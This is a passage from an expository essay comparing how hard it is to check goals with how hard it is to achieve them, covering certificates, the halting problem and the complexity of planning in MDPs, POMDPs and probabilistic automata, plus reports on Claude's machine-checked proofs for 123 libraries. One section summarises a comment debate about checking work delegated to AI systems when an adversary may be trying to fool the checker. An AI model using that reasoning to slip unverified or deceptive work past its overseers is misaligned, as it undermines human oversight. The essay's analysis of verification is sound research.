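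Peyrichou explains the asymmetry by noting that a checker has to deal with whatever string arrives, while a producer may be free to stick to easy cases. This advantage can vanish when the producer has to meet an extra requirement. Peyrichou cites a 1992 proof by Brew that generating a sentence from a given collection of words is NP-complete even for context-free grammars, although checking whether any one sentence is grammatical takes polynomial time. Similarly, making a semiprime is easy, but finding two primes whose product is a particular 2,000-digit number requires factoring that number.

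### What a certificate changes

Each of these examples becomes easier to check if the producer supplies a certificate.

For a semiprime, the certificate is the pair of factors. The checker multiplies them and tests whether each is prime, which takes polynomial time.

A string's certificate is the list of rules that produced it, which the checker can replay. This list is short for a context-free grammar but may be exponentially long for a context-sensitive one.

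For a program that halts, the certificate can be the number of steps it takes. The checker runs the program for that many steps and sees whether it stops. This number may be enormous, because no computable function of a program's length bounds how long halting programs of that length run. If one did, anyone could decide whether a program halts by running it up to the bound.

No system of certificates that a computer can check covers every program that never halts. If one did, a computer could decide whether any program halts by running it while searching through all possible certificates. Eventually, either the program would stop or the search would find a valid certificate. Such a method is impossible because the halting problem is undecidable.

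### A general solver can also evaluate

There is a limit to how far checking can be harder than optimizing. Suppose a solver accepts any set of candidates and reports the highest score in it. Write BEST(S) for the highest score in the set S. If the set has a single member x, then

BEST({x}) = U(x),

so the solver has just evaluated x. A courier with a machine that finds the length of the shortest permitted route can learn the length of a particular route by permitting only that one. For such a solver, evaluation is never harder than optimization.

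Wentworth's example is consistent with this. Writing a program that prints "hello" solves the problem for one set, the set of all programs. No machine can determine for every list of programs whether at least one of them halts, because such a machine could decide whether any given program halts by taking a list with only that program on it, and the halting problem is undecidable.

The argument requires the solver to report a score. A solver that only returns the best candidate would return x from the set {x}, which reveals nothing about x's score. Such a solver could still compare x with outcomes whose scores are known. If it picks x over an outcome worth 50 points, then x is worth at least 50, and enough comparisons will narrow the score down. With a yes-or-no goal, these comparisons can reveal nothing about whether x succeeds. The solver may choose x over a known failure even if x also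 fails, and it may choose a known success over x even if x also succeeds.

So a goal can be easy to achieve and hard to check only when the agent has enough freedom to avoid the hard cases. Agents often lack that freedom. A courier, for example, can't choose the addresses, the weather or the traffic. A planner that can handle any combination of these is much more like the general solver than like the author of the "hello" program.

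### The argument under Wentworth's post

In the comments, readers argue about whether this matters when people delegate work, for instance to AI systems. Most of the exchange is between one reader who is optimistic about checking and another who is skeptical.

The optimist begins with everyday cases. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that software is useful without being able to write it. Wentworth's example, the optimist says, is like a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. It is hard to judge whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies, but a twelve-inch pile is easy to make, so the person who wants the sand can just ask for a taller pile.

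The same goes for programs. Suppose someone asks for a program that halts and receives a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. This program halts only if the axioms are inconsistent. The requester can say "try again" and wait for a program that obviously halts.

This is a good answer if the requester has a test that may reject good candidates but never accepts a bad one. For example, the requester could accept only programs in which every loop repeats a fixed number of times. Another commenter notes that many websites similarly offer users a simpler format instead of letting them post HTML, the code that makes up web pages, because it is hard to verify that HTML is harmless.

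A strict test always rejects some good programs. Suppose a test accepts only programs that take a whole number, always halt and return a whole number. If the accepted programs are listed as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, we can write a program that takes a number n, runs Pₙ on n and adds 1 to the result. This program always halts, but its answer on each n differs from Pₙ's, so the test must reject it and every other program that computes the same function. Most requesters could tolerate this, since they usually want much more ordinary programs.

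The skeptic replies that checking is likely to be hard when there is an adversary, because a checker has to work for every possible input and the adversary will look for inputs that fool it. Asking for another attempt doesn't help much if the next candidate is also a trick. The skeptic adds that everyday cases give a biased picture, because people mostly outsource work that is easy to check. Reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. If missing one meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The skeptic also thinks that writing a secure program takes less work than checking whether somebody else's is secure.

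The point about adversaries holds for requesters who rely on their own judgment, but not for those with a strict test. If a test accepts only programs that halt, any program that passes it halts, no matter who wrote it or why. Likewise, someone who buys semiprimes and insists on seeing the factors can't be sold a product of three primes. But for many goals, people have no strict test, or only one that rejects nearly everything they want.

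The optimist replies that nobody would be competent to write papers under threat of a death sentence either. For delegation, it is enough that cheats run a meaningful risk of being caught. The optimist agrees that verifying arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, and says this is because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to look everywhere. But confirming a flaw is easy once somebody points it out, so people could have AI systems search for flaws and check only the flaws those systems report.

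An input that breaks a program is a certificate that the program is insecure, but no single input can certify that it is secure, because security is a claim about all inputs. A third commenter objects that finding a flaw, fixing it and searching again therefore never gives people reason to believe that everything is fine. This seems right about proof, but a search can still provide evidence. If a searcher reliably finds flaws that people have planted on purpose, its failure to find any more is evidence of security, though weaker evidence if the real flaws are of a different kind from the planted ones.

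The optimist asks for an example of a vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. The skeptic replies that people would mostly fail to notice such examples, so not having seen any is very weak evidence that they are rare. The skeptic also argues that juries are unreliable, which suggests that people often can't tell when one lawyer has exposed a hole in another's case. Another commenter doubts this because juries may also go wrong when courts explain the criteria badly or jurors ignore them.

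The optimist then suggests looking for less extreme cases, such as flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. Software also allows an independent test, because someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can demonstrate it by attacking the system. The optimist has looked at some results of the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone had explained them. The optimist has the stronger argument for software, but it is less clear what test could replace the attack in a dispute about, say, the effects of a policy over fifty years.

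A different commenter objects to Wentworth's use of P versus NP. P and NP are classes of yes-or-no problems, and NP allows any valid system of certificates. Suppose an algorithm can find a certificate for every "yes" and report when there is none. A checker could then ignore any submitted certificate and run the algorithm instead, so if people may choose the system of certificates, checking is never harder than finding. This argument is correct, and like the one about sets with a single member, it involves a solver that has to handle every instance. But Wentworth asks a different question, which is how hard it is to judge an object that comes without a certificate, and whoever wrote the "hello" program has no algorithm that works for every instance.

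### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) provides evidence on the software example. It describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Such proofs had required years of expert effort. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing, which means running programs on many automatically generated inputs to see whether they crash.

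According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covers 239 of the small programs that feed inputs to the libraries. Claude had to prove that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on every input under 64 megabytes. Rocq, an automated proof checker, then confirmed the proofs.

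Because the inputs and memory are limited, this question is decidable, and neither the halting theorem nor Rice's theorem rules out a general method. But there are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs, too many to try. Unlike a search for flaws, a proof can certify that a claim holds for all of them.

These certificates are huge, totaling 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*). The Russian technology site OpenNET puts the average at about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction (*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). This supports the view, shared by the optimist and the skeptic, that verifying existing software can take far more work than writing it.

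The results fit less well with the idea that secure software is easy to write. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. The original programmers had not achieved the goal that Claude was trying to verify. Avoiding every crash is hard too, so ordinary software isn't a clean example of a goal that is hard to check but easy to achieve. In some cases Claude had to change the code before it could prove anything, which is a version of the optimist's "try again". Claude couldn't prove some programs, and EconoTimes notes that Anthropic is publishing their specifications.

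The proofs apply to a simplified model of a computer that runs one thread at a time on a RISC-V processor, a less common design than the x86 chips in most PCs. They don't cover hardware faults or interactions between threads. The model can be extended. A week later, the security firm Zellic announced a proof that covers a whole x86 program running on Linux (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

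A proof also depends on its specification, the formal statement of what the program should do. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to choosing the right specification and model. Anthropic largely avoided this problem by using a simple requirement that fuzz tests already check, that the program doesn't crash. The problem is harder to avoid with more ambitious goals. OpenNET describes another part of the project, in which Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and a proof that it follows a formal description of the behavior of CPython, the standard interpreter. The researchers still compared the two interpreters on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining programs, around 850, were all known edge cases.

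## Judging a plan and finding a plan in Markov decision processes

The dispatcher's timetables require no prediction, but the outcomes of most plans depend partly on chance. Planning theorists study how hard it is to evaluate such plans and to find good ones. The goals in their models are trivial to score, so all the difficulty comes from predicting outcomes and searching for plans.

### States, actions, policies and values

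A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of

- a finite set of states, including a starting state s₀,
- a finite set of actions,
- the probability P(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′,
- a reward R(s, a, s′) for each such move, and
- a horizon T, which is the number of steps the agent can take.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier. The agent always sees the current state. A policy π assigns an action π(s, k) to every state s and every number k of remaining steps. Its value in state s with k steps left is the total reward the agent can expect from then on:

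V_π(s, k) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + V_π(s′, k − 1)], where a = π(s, k).

The sum runs over all next states s′, and V_π(s, 0) = 0. The value of the whole policy is V_π(s₀, T). This is the V(π) of the first section, where the outcome is a complete run of T steps and its utility is the total reward.

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) also has a set of signals and a probability for each signal that depends on the action and the states before and after it. The agent sees only the signals, so a policy assigns an action to every sequence of signals. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, by Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, defines the two models in roughly this way. The threshold question for both models is whether any policy has a value of at least K.

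### Building a sand castle

Littman and colleagues illustrate planning when outcomes depend on chance with a builder on a beach. All that matters is whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle. The builder starts with neither and wants a castle. At each step, the builder can take one of two actions.

- **Dig.** If there is no moat, digging produces one with probability 1/2.
- **Erect.** This produces a castle with probability 1/4 if there is no moat and 1/2 if there is one. If the attempt fails, any moat collapses with probability 1/2.

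A castle stays up once it is built. If the builder gets a reward of 1 when the castle goes up and nothing otherwise, the value of a plan is its probability of success. There are four fixed sequences of two steps.

- **Erect, erect.** The first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4. If it fails, the second succeeds with probability 1/4. The total is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 7/16.
- **Dig, erect.** Half the time there is a moat, so the total is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8.
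- **Erect, dig.** Only the first step can produce a castle, so the total is 1/4.
- **Dig, dig.** The builder never tries to erect a castle, so the total is 0.

The best of these is to erect twice. Finding it took four evaluations, and this method would take 2ⁿ evaluations for a plan of n steps.

A policy can also depend on what has happened so far. If a builder can try to erect the castle only once, digging twice first gives a success probability of 7/16. Littman and colleagues compare this with a policy of digging until a moat appears, up to a maximum of three times, and then erecting the castle. This policy succeeds slightly more often, with probability 15/32, and takes only 1.75 digs on average.

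### Working backwards from the last step

A policy for three steps in this world has 12 entries, one for each of the four states at each step. With two actions to choose from, there are 2¹² = 4,096 such policies, but nobody has to evaluate them all. The planner can start with the last step, find the best action in each state, and use the results to find the best action one step earlier. In symbols,

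V(s, k) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + V(s′, k − 1)].

If one step is left, erecting is best and succeeds with probability 1/4 without a moat and 1/2 with one. If two steps are left and there is a moat, erecting succeeds at once with probability 1/2. With probability 1/4 it fails but leaves the moat standing, and with probability 1/4 it fails and the moat collapses. The total probability of success is 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 11/16. Continuing in this way gives the following values.

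| Steps left | Best chance without a moat | Best chance with a moat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 7/16 | 11/16 |
| 3 | 37/64 | 25/32 |

With three steps and no moat, erecting first gives 37/64, or about 0.578, and digging first gives the average of 11/16 and 7/16, or about 0.563. Digging is never worthwhile in this world, however many steps there are, but with six steps left the difference is tiny: erecting first gives 0.8220 and digging first gives 0.8218.

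This method, called dynamic programming, works because the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Finding the best policy takes about as many operations as evaluating one policy, times the number of actions. If the numbers of states, actions and steps are all at most K, this is on the order of K⁴ operations (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026, *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*). So when the states of an MDP are listed one by one, both evaluation and optimization take polynomial time.

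Finding an optimal policy is probably still slightly harder than evaluating a given one. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding an optimal policy is P-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems in P, and using many processors in parallel most likely can't speed it up much. Evaluating a policy is in the class PL, whose problems are well suited to parallel computers.

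### Large worlds with short descriptions

A world with m yes-or-no facts has 2ᵐ states. The sand castle has two facts and four states, but 40 facts would give about a trillion states. A table of the probabilities of moving between them would have about 10²⁴ entries for each action, so people describe such worlds with rules instead, such as "if there is no moat, digging produces one with probability 1/2." Dynamic programming still gives the right answer, but it has to go through all 2ᵐ states.

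With n steps and two possible actions at each step, there are also 2ⁿ fixed sequences of actions. It is hard to predict what one sequence will do because there are so many states, and hard to find a good sequence because there are so many to search. For fixed sequences in compactly described worlds, evaluating a plan is therefore PP-complete, and finding a good enough plan is NP^PP-complete.

Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk (1997), in *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains*, give a short proof that evaluation is PP-hard. Their world has only one action. The first time the agent takes it, every variable of a logical formula is randomly set to true or false. The second time, the agent reaches the goal if the formula is true. With the dispatcher's formula, the plan succeeds with probability 7/16. Computing this probability means counting satisfying assignments,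 even though the agent has no choice to make.

In the harder problem, the planner chooses some of the variables and chance determines the rest. For example, the dispatcher decides when parcels a and b go out, and coin tosses determine when c and d do.

| Dispatcher's choice | Tosses for c and d that satisfy all five shops |
|---|---|
| a and b in the morning | 0 of 4 |
| a in the morning, b in the afternoon | 2 of 4 |
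| a in the afternoon, b in the morning | 3 of 4 |
| a and b in the afternoon | 2 of 4 |

Only the third choice succeeds more than half the time. With 50 parcels to choose and 50 left to chance, the table would have 2⁵⁰ rows, and each entry would count successes over 2⁵⁰ combinations. Littman and colleagues use the name E-MAJSAT for the problem of deciding whether any choice succeeds more than half the time, and they prove that it is NP^PP-complete.

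### Guessing a plan and then evaluating it

The table below gives the main results for plans with a limited number of steps. "Listed" means that the description names every state.

| World and type of plan | Evaluating a given plan | Finding a good enough plan |
|---|---|---|
| Listed MDP, policies that can use the current state | polynomial | polynomial |
| Listed MDP, fixed sequences of actions | polynomial | NP-complete |
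| Listed MDP, partly ordered plans, averaged over all permitted orders | PP-complete | NP-complete |
| Compactly described MDP, fixed sequences of actions | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Listed POMDP, policies that can use all past signals | polynomial in the length of the policy, which may be exponential | PSPACE-complete |
| Listed world, two or more agents with separate signals | polynomial in the length of the policies, which may be exponential | NEXP-complete |

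In every row, the goal is trivial to score. Someone with a record of what happened only has to add up the rewards or check whether the last state is a goal state. On the beach, this means seeing whether there is a castle. An agent can therefore have a very simple goal and still face an intractable planning problem.

It also makes little difference whether the goal is a yes-or-no condition or a total of rewards. Suppose we rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, pick one of the T steps at random, and award a prize with probability equal to the reward at that step. The chance of winning the prize is then the expected total reward divided by T, so the same policy maximizes both. Littman and colleagues describe a similar argument by Condon for rewards that count for less the later they come.

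The results for finding a plan largely follow a pattern that Littman and colleagues point out. A planner can find a good enough plan by guessing one and evaluating it, so if evaluation is in a class C, the search is in NP^C, which is NP with an oracle for C. In many cases the search is also complete for NP^C. For fixed sequences in a listed MDP, evaluation takes polynomial time, so the oracle adds no power and the search is NP-complete. In a compactly described world, C is PP, which gives NP^PP.

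The pattern assumes that the plan is short enough to write down. Finding a plan also isn't always harder than evaluating one. If plans in a compactly described world may contain loops, both tasks are PSPACE-complete. A computer with enough memory to evaluate one plan can try all the others one at a time, reusing the same memory.

Partly ordered plans are an exception to this pattern. Suppose a courier's plan lists the stops but requires only that the bakery come before the school, and the driver picks one of the permitted orders at random. Evaluating such a plan means averaging over all those orders, which is PP-complete even in a listed world. Finding a good plan is only NP-complete, and so presumably easier. If the average over several orders is above the threshold, at least one of those orders is above it too. Like the programmer who wrote the "hello" program, the planner can therefore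 avoid the cases that are hard to check, in this case by ignoring loosely specified plans and looking for a fixed sequence, which is easy to evaluate.

### Why restricting plans can make finding one harder

Allowing fewer plans can make the search harder. In a listed MDP, finding the best policy takes polynomial time, but finding a good enough fixed sequence of actions is NP-complete.

We can adapt the proof's example to the dispatcher. Suppose an inspector will visit one of the five shops, chosen at random, and the dispatcher only needs that shop to be content. A dispatcher who sees which shop the inspector has chosen can grant one of that shop's wishes, but one who has to fix the timetable beforehand needs it to work for every shop to be certain of success. Finding such a timetable is 3-SAT. If a and b go out in the morning and c and d in the afternoon, four of the five shops are content,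 so the plan succeeds with probability 4/5. A plan that is certain to succeed exists only if the formula is satisfiable.

Each state in this world records which shop the inspector chose, which parcel comes next, and whether the shop is already content. For 400 shops and 100 parcels, that makes about 80,000 states, which a computer can easily list. Evaluating any one timetable is also easy, but it is hard to choose actions that have to work in many different states at once. Littman and colleagues explain that a limit on a plan's size can create this difficulty by forcing the planner to use the same action in different states. If only the number of steps is limited, the planner can still treat each state separately, so dynamic programming works.

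Restricting the policy can also make planning easier. For a POMDP with a limited number of steps, finding an unrestricted policy is PSPACE-complete, but finding one of limited size is NP-complete. A small policy can serve as a certificate because the planner can write it down and evaluate it quickly, while an unrestricted policy may be too long to write down.

### Planning with signals

Suppose fog hides the moat, and a helper who looks for it reports correctly three times out of four. After one dig, the builder assigns probability 1/2 to there being a moat. If the helper then reports a moat, this probability rises to 3/4. The builder's *belief* is the probability of each state given everything the builder has done and seen, and the builder can update it using Bayes' rule. The best action depends only on the belief and the number of steps left, so a POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states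 are beliefs. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and the number that an agent can reach may grow exponentially with the number of steps.

Policies become much larger too. With two possible signals per step, an agent that acts for ten steps needs a decision for each of 1,023 sequences of signals (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512). If there are two actions, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible policies. A builder who could see the moat and the castle would need a policy with only 40 entries for ten steps.

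Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning in POMDPs with a limited horizon is PSPACE-complete. The problem is in PSPACE because a computer can explore the tree of possible signals and actions one branch at a time, as in the courier's contest with the road authority. They also showed that probably no efficient procedure can carry out an optimal policy step by step, even after unlimited preparation. So a planner with unlimited time might be unable to pass on the results in a form that an ordinary agent could use.

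Missing information can therefore lower the best achievable score and, in some worlds, make the best plan much harder to compute. The courier waiting for a call from one of two clinics had too little information, but the best plan was obvious. But less information doesn't always mean more computation. For listed worlds with a limited horizon, planning is P-complete if the agent sees the state, PSPACE-complete if it sees signals, and NP-complete if it sees nothing. An agent that sees nothing doesn't have to prepare for different signals, so a fixed sequence of actions is enough.

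### When a nearly optimal plan is enough

Simulation usually gives a good enough estimate of a plan's value, as in the example of the courier and the jammed streets. After 10,000 runs, the estimated chance of success is within one percentage point of the true chance about 95% of the time. Simulation is practical even in a world with 2⁴⁰ states, because each run visits only a few of them.

Accepting approximate values doesn't make the search easy. If the dispatcher controls every parcel and nothing is left to chance, each timetable has a value of 0 or 1. A planner that could estimate the best value to within 0.4 could solve 3-SAT. Similarly, estimating the best value in a POMDP to within a fixed error is PSPACE-hard in general.

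Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, found a broad class of POMDPs for which approximate planning is much easier. They require the signals to be reasonably informative. Let b and b′ be any two beliefs about the current state, and let Ob and Ob′ be the probabilities of the next signal under each. A POMDP is γ-observable if

‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ γ × ‖b − b′‖₁

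at every step, where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. So if two beliefs differ a lot, they must also lead to noticeably different expectations about the signals. For instance, a sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2. The condition doesn't restrict how actions change the state. This is useful because people can often install better sensors but can't change how the world works.

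In such a world, old information soon stops mattering. With only two states, the sensor just described is right three times out of four, so each report multiplies or divides the odds by three. Suppose eight out of ten reports say that there is a moat, and nobody has touched it in the meantime. The odds in favor of a moat then rise by a factor of 3⁶ = 729. A builder who started at even odds now puts them at 729 to 1, and one who started at 10 to 1 against puts them at about 73 to 1 in favor, so both are nearly certain that there is a moat.

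Golowich and colleagues prove that something similar happens in every observable POMDP. Taking the same action can't move two beliefs further apart. A misleading signal sometimes can, but on average the signals bring them together exponentially fast. The planner can therefore forget everything except the most recent actions and signals, and apply dynamic programming to these short histories. If there are S states, A actions, O signals and H steps, finding a policy within ε of the best takes time

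H × (O × A)^(C log(SH/ε)/γ⁴),

where C is a constant. This is *quasipolynomial* for fixed γ, meaning that the exponent grows only like a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. For a problem of size 1,000, a quasipolynomial such as n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, compared with 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ.

But this guarantee has little practical use, because the proof only shows that each step multiplies the average disagreement by at most 1 − γ⁴/2⁴⁰. For γ = 1/2, reducing the disagreement to a third could take about 2 × 10¹³ steps. Beliefs in the moat example converge far faster, so a short memory may work well even where the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

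In November 2026, Dobson and colleagues extended the result to *decodable* POMDPs. A POMDP is decodable if some rule can guess the state from the latest signal and be right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. Suppose a sensor reports which street a van is on but not which side. Guessing the side at random is right half the time, so ρ = 1/2. This POMDP isn't observable for any γ above zero, because the two sides of a street always give the same signals. But every observable POMDP is decodable, with ρ at least some constant times γ².

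Their algorithm works because an agent who keeps guessing will soon be right. With ρ = 1/10, at least one of 44 guesses is right with probability 99%. An agent who knew which guess was the latest correct one could ignore everything before it. The agent doesn't know this, so the algorithm tracks the probability that each recent guess is the latest correct one, rounds these probabilities, and applies dynamic programming to the result. For fixed ρ this also takes quasipolynomial time. Fixing ρ matters because picking one of S states at random is right with probability 1/S in any POMDP, but with ρ = 1/S the running time is exponential in S.

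Decodability is also easier to check. Dobson and colleagues show that a linear program can compute the largest possible ρ in polynomial time, but computing the largest possible γ is NP-hard. So a planner may be unable to determine how observable a world is, even with a full description of its sensors.

### The lower bound that lost its support

Golowich and colleagues also argued that their algorithm is close to the best possible. They proved that, if the exponential-time hypothesis is true, no algorithm can plan in time K^(o(log K)) for fixed γ, where K is the largest of the numbers of states, actions, signals and steps. The hypothesis is widely believed but unproven.

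They had a good reason to assume more than P ≠ NP. If planning in observable POMDPs were NP-hard, their algorithm would solve every problem in NP in quasipolynomial time, which almost nobody expects. They instead translated 3-SAT formulas into very large planning problems. Each round has a randomly chosen clause that is hidden from the agent. The agent sets all the variables, many at a time, while a noisy sensor occasionally reveals the clause. If the formula is satisfiable, the agent can pass every round. If it isn't, the agent will probably fail at least one, because with so many rounds it is likely to get no useful signal in one of them and pick an assignment that fails. For n variables, K is about 2^(c√n) for some constant c, so (log K)² is proportional to n. An algorithm that ran in time K^(o(log K)) would therefore solve 3-SAT in time 2^(o(n)).

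This is no longer a reason to think that no such planning algorithm exists, as it seemed to be in 2022, because there are now 3-SAT algorithms with this running time. Dobson and colleagues note that the same construction applies to decodable POMDPs, so the corresponding bound for them has lost its support too. Both bounds may still be true, and the refutation doesn't provide a faster planning algorithm.

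The translation is still valid and provides some evidence. A polynomial-time algorithm for observable POMDPs would solve 3-SAT in time 2^(O(√n)), far faster than the new algorithms, whose exponents grow almost as fast as n. A slightly weaker assumption would restore most of the bound. For example, if 3-SAT can't be solved in time 2^(n^0.99), then observable POMDPs can't be solved in time K^((log K)^0.98).

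Another of their results needs only the assumption that P ≠ NP, although they state it under the exponential-time hypothesis. It concerns signals that distinguish every pair of states but not every pair of beliefs. Suppose state 1a produces signal 1 or 2, state 1b produces 3 or 4, state 2a produces 1 or 3, and state 2b produces 2 or 4, with equal chances. Any two of these states produce signals with different probabilities. But if the world switches at random between 1a and 1b at every step, all four signals are equally likely, and the same is true of 2a and 2b, so the agent can't tell which pair it is in. Golowich and colleagues use such pairs to hide which clause of a formula the agent has to satisfy. For a formula with m clauses, the best policy has value 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1 − 1/m if it isn't. The planning problem is only polynomially larger than the formula,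 so a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the best value, even with an error somewhat smaller than 1/m, would show that P = NP.

### Several agents with separate information

Planning becomes harder still if two or more agents work towards the same goal but see different signals and can't freely share them. Each agent needs a policy that depends only on its own signals. Bernstein and colleagues prove that deciding whether two agents have a good enough pair of policies is NEXP-complete, even if the horizon is shorter than the number of states. In NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, every "yes" answer has a certificate of at most exponential length that a computer can check in exponential time. Here the certificate is the pair of policies, so this is again a matter of guessing a plan and then evaluating it.

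Theorists have proved that P and NEXP are different, so no polynomial-time algorithm for this problem exists, whether or not P = NP. If P = NP, every problem in NEXP would have an exponential-time algorithm.

The proof uses a puzzle that asks whether tiles of certain types can fill an n × n board, given rules about which types can be neighbors. A number n with 30 binary digits can describe a board with about 10¹⁸ squares, so the board can be exponentially larger than the puzzle's description. In the planning problem, each agent sees one of two randomly chosen squares and has to name a tile for it. If the squares are the same, the answers must match, and if the squares are neighbors, the rules must allow the two tiles to be neighbors. The agents can be sure of passing only if both work from the same valid tiling of the whole board.

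To keep the planning problem small, its state records only one binary digit of each square's location. The agents then have to repeat their locations digit by digit, without knowing which digit the rules will check, and they receive a penalty for a wrong digit. As they do this, the state also tracks whether the squares are the same or neighbors.

A single agent can wait for a signal and then work out what to do next. With two agents, each agent's best response to a signal depends on what the other will do, which depends on a signal the first hasn't seen. So they have to agree beforehand on what each will do after every possible sequence of signals.

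The result holds even if the two agents' signals together always reveal the exact state. If these agents could share their signals at every step, they could plan as one agent in an ordinary MDP with the same states, actions and rewards, and planning would take polynomial time.

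## What is undecidable about planning without a time limit

The planning problems in the last section were all decidable, because each had a limited number of steps and a computer could in principle try every plan. Without a limit, there are infinitely many plans to try. The problem is still decidable if the agent can see the current state, because some best policy always takes the same action in the same state. With ten states and two actions, there are only 1,024 such policies, and methods faster than trying them all find the best one in polynomial time. If the agent can't see the state, finding a good enough plan can become undecidable, even when the goal is trivial to score and each plan is easy to evaluate.

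### A gate around the corner

Suppose a courier has to drive through a gate that is out of sight, and has a faulty remote control. The gate starts out shut. The courier presses "open" and "close" in some order and then drives, hoping that the gate is open. The buttons work like this:

| Button and current state | Gate shut afterwards | Gate open afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "Open", gate shut | 1/2 | 1/2 |
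| "Open", gate open | 0 | 1 |
| "Close", gate shut | 1 | 0 |
| "Close", gate open | 1/2 | 1/2 |

This is a *probabilistic finite automaton*. Such an automaton consists of

- a finite set of states, with a probability of starting in each,
- a finite set of symbols, each with a matrix of transition probabilities, and
- a set of accepting states.

A *word* is a finite sequence of symbols, and its acceptance probability is the chance that the automaton is in an accepting state after the last symbol. Here the symbols are the two buttons, and "open" is the only accepting state.

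A probabilistic automaton is a POMDP whose agent receives the same signal at every step and so learns nothing from it (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013, *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*). The automaton's symbols are the actions, its words are the plans, and its accepting states are the goal.

We evaluate the plan "open, close, open" by starting with the probabilities (1, 0) for shut and open and multiplying by one matrix for each press.

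1. After "open": (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 0, 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1) = (1/2, 1/2).
2. After "close": (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2, 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2) = (3/4, 1/4).
3. After "open": (3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 0, 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1) = (3/8, 5/8).

The plan succeeds with probability 5/8. In general, if π lists the starting probabilities, M₁ to Mₘ are the matrices of the symbols in the word, and f has a 1 for each accepting state and a 0 for every other state, the acceptance probability is

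π M₁ M₂ … Mₘ f.

With seven states, each symbol takes 49 multiplications, so even a plan of a million steps is easy to evaluate.

The number 5/8 is 0.101 in binary. If we write 1 for "open" and 0 for "close", these digits are the courier's presses in reverse order. This works for every plan, because "close" halves the probability p that the gate is open and "open" changes it to (1 + p)/2. So although the gate has only two states, the probability that it is open records every press except any "close" presses at the start, when the gate is already shut. Larger automata are hard to analyze because probabilities can store unlimited information in this way.

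The threshold question for automata is whether any word has an acceptance probability above a given number λ. For the gate, the answer is yes for every λ below 1, since pressing "open" n times succeeds with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. But no algorithm can answer the question correctly for all automata. Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda first proved this in 1969, and it is true for any fixed λ strictly between 0 and 1. The algorithm is given every transition probability exactly, so the planner's problem doesn't come from missing information about how the world works.

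A computer can confirm any "yes" answer by listing the words in order of length and evaluating each one until it finds one above λ. If no such word exists, the search never ends. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) gives the same explanation of why planning is undecidable for an agent that sees nothing. So, as with the running times of halting programs, no computable function of an automaton's description bounds the length of the shortest good enough word.

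### Matching tiles

Rote (2025), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, proves the theorem using a puzzle called the Post Correspondence Problem. The puzzle gives a list of tiles, each with one word on its top half and another on its bottom half, and an unlimited supply of each tile. The question is whether some row of tiles spells the same word along the top and the bottom. Suppose there are two tiles:

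- Tile 1 has *a* on the top and *ab* on the bottom.
- Tile 2 has *bb* on the top and *b* on the bottom.

Placing tile 1 before tile 2 spells *abb* on both halves. The general puzzle is undecidable because one can design tiles that match only if they spell out a given program's complete run, from start to halt. Turlough Neary showed in 2015 that five tiles are enough for this.

Rote builds an automaton with one symbol for each tile, so a word is a row of tiles. The aim is to make the probability of accepting a word depend on whether the top and bottom of the row match.

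The first step is to turn words into numbers. Replacing *a* with 11 and *b* with 12 turns *abb* into 111212, which we can read as the decimal 0.111212. Adding a word on the right is then simple arithmetic. If v has |v| digits, then

0.vv′ = 0.v + 10^(−|v|) × 0.v′.

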